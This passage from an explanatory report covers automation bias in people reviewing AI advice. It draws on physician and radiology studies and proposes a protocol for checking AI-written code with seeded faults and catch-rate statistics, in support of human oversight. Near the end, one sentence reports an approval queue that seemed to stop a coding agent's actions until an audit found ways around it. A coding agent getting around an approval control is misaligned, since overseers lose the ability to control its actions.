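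Citations can have the same effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that access to a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a source that physicians judged to support it, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. These differences may partly exist because physicians who already agreed with the advice were more likely to think the source supported it.

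Other formats have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model showed step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) may explain part of this variation. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can rerun a failing test in seconds, but a paragraph on why the code is correct takes nearly as long to verify as the code itself.

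Warnings about specific cases seem more promising than general warnings about bias. In Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment, training about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

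The traffic light reminded physicians to be careful, but it also gave them information about which advice was wrong, so the trial was partly a test of adding other AI checkers. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. A wrongly green light could do the same damage as the green ticks in the redesigned agent interface, so a proper test would count the errors that physicians missed under a green light.

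Showing reviewers the errors they missed may help too. The programmers who saw their results between rounds then caught nearly twice as many silent defects, though practice could explain the improvement. Feedback on every verdict can make reviewers stricter when flaws are rare. Feedback only on missed errors should avoid this, but the organisation has to know what those errors were, and seeding errors is the easiest way to ensure that it does.

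### A protocol for 100 code changes a day

A developer responsible for 100 AI-written code changes a day would need 18 hours to check them all if each took as long as it took programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study to fix a silent defect in a single function. The developer therefore has to leave most of the changes to automated checks and spend enough time on the rest.

One possible daily schedule has 27 full reviews: the 20 riskiest changes, five chosen at random from the other 80, and two with seeded faults. At 12 minutes each, the reviews take 324 minutes. Six ten-minute breaks and 15 minutes of feedback bring the total to 6 hours and 39 minutes.

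In the table, "AI review" means people checked AI output or advice of any kind, and "another field" means the evidence comes from work without AI. The specific numbers of changes, minutes and faults are inferred.

| Step | Status | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort changes by risk, and add a random sample of the rest | Tested on AI review | Sending doubtful sentences to people raised accuracy in fact-checking; nobody has tested this exact split on code |
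| 2. Before reading the agent's summary, write down what the change must do and one test that could expose a fault | Inferred | Adapts judging first, which had mixed results with Xu and colleagues and Everett and colleagues |
| 3. Read the code and run that test before looking at explanations or an AI reviewer's verdict | Inferred | Explanations can increase deference to wrong advice, but nobody has tested this order on code |
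| 4. For changes that are hard to undo, state the most likely way the change could be wrong before approving it | Tested on AI review | Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance with forcing prompts, but not over a full day of reviews |
| 5. Record the test, the result and the verdict, then reopen the change only for new evidence | Inferred | Follows from the stove experiments |
| 6. Use a visibly different approval screen for changes that are hard to undo | Tested in another field | Varied warnings helped with phone apps; linking the variation to risk is inferred |
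| 7. Take ten minutes away from reviewing after every four changes | Tested in another field | Breaks helped in monitoring tasks, where signals disappear quickly |
| 8. Include two realistic seeded faults, and remove them automatically whatever the verdict | Tested in another field | Frequent targets changed people's criterion in visual search; AI studies have used planted errors only for measurement |
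| 9. At the end of the day, show the developer any seeded faults they missed and the tests that would have caught them | Tested on AI review | Programmers improved after seeing their results, but they had also had practice |

If a reviewer catches an urgent problem with a live system, they should be able to stop the change immediately and write the note afterwards. The organisation should also reject a harmless test change now and then to confirm that rejection blocks it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an approval queue that appeared to stop an agent's actions until an audit found ways around it.

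Two seeded faults a day come to about 40 in a month. If the developer catches 24 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. A month of data is therefore enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to detect a modest effect from one step of the protocol.

A team could find that out by using the step on randomly chosen days and omitting it on the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60%, it would need about 95 seeded faults with the step and 95 without it. One developer would take around 95 working days to get through them, while a team of ten could finish in two weeks. The team should also count false alarms, in case the step has only made people more willing to flag faults, not better at finding them.
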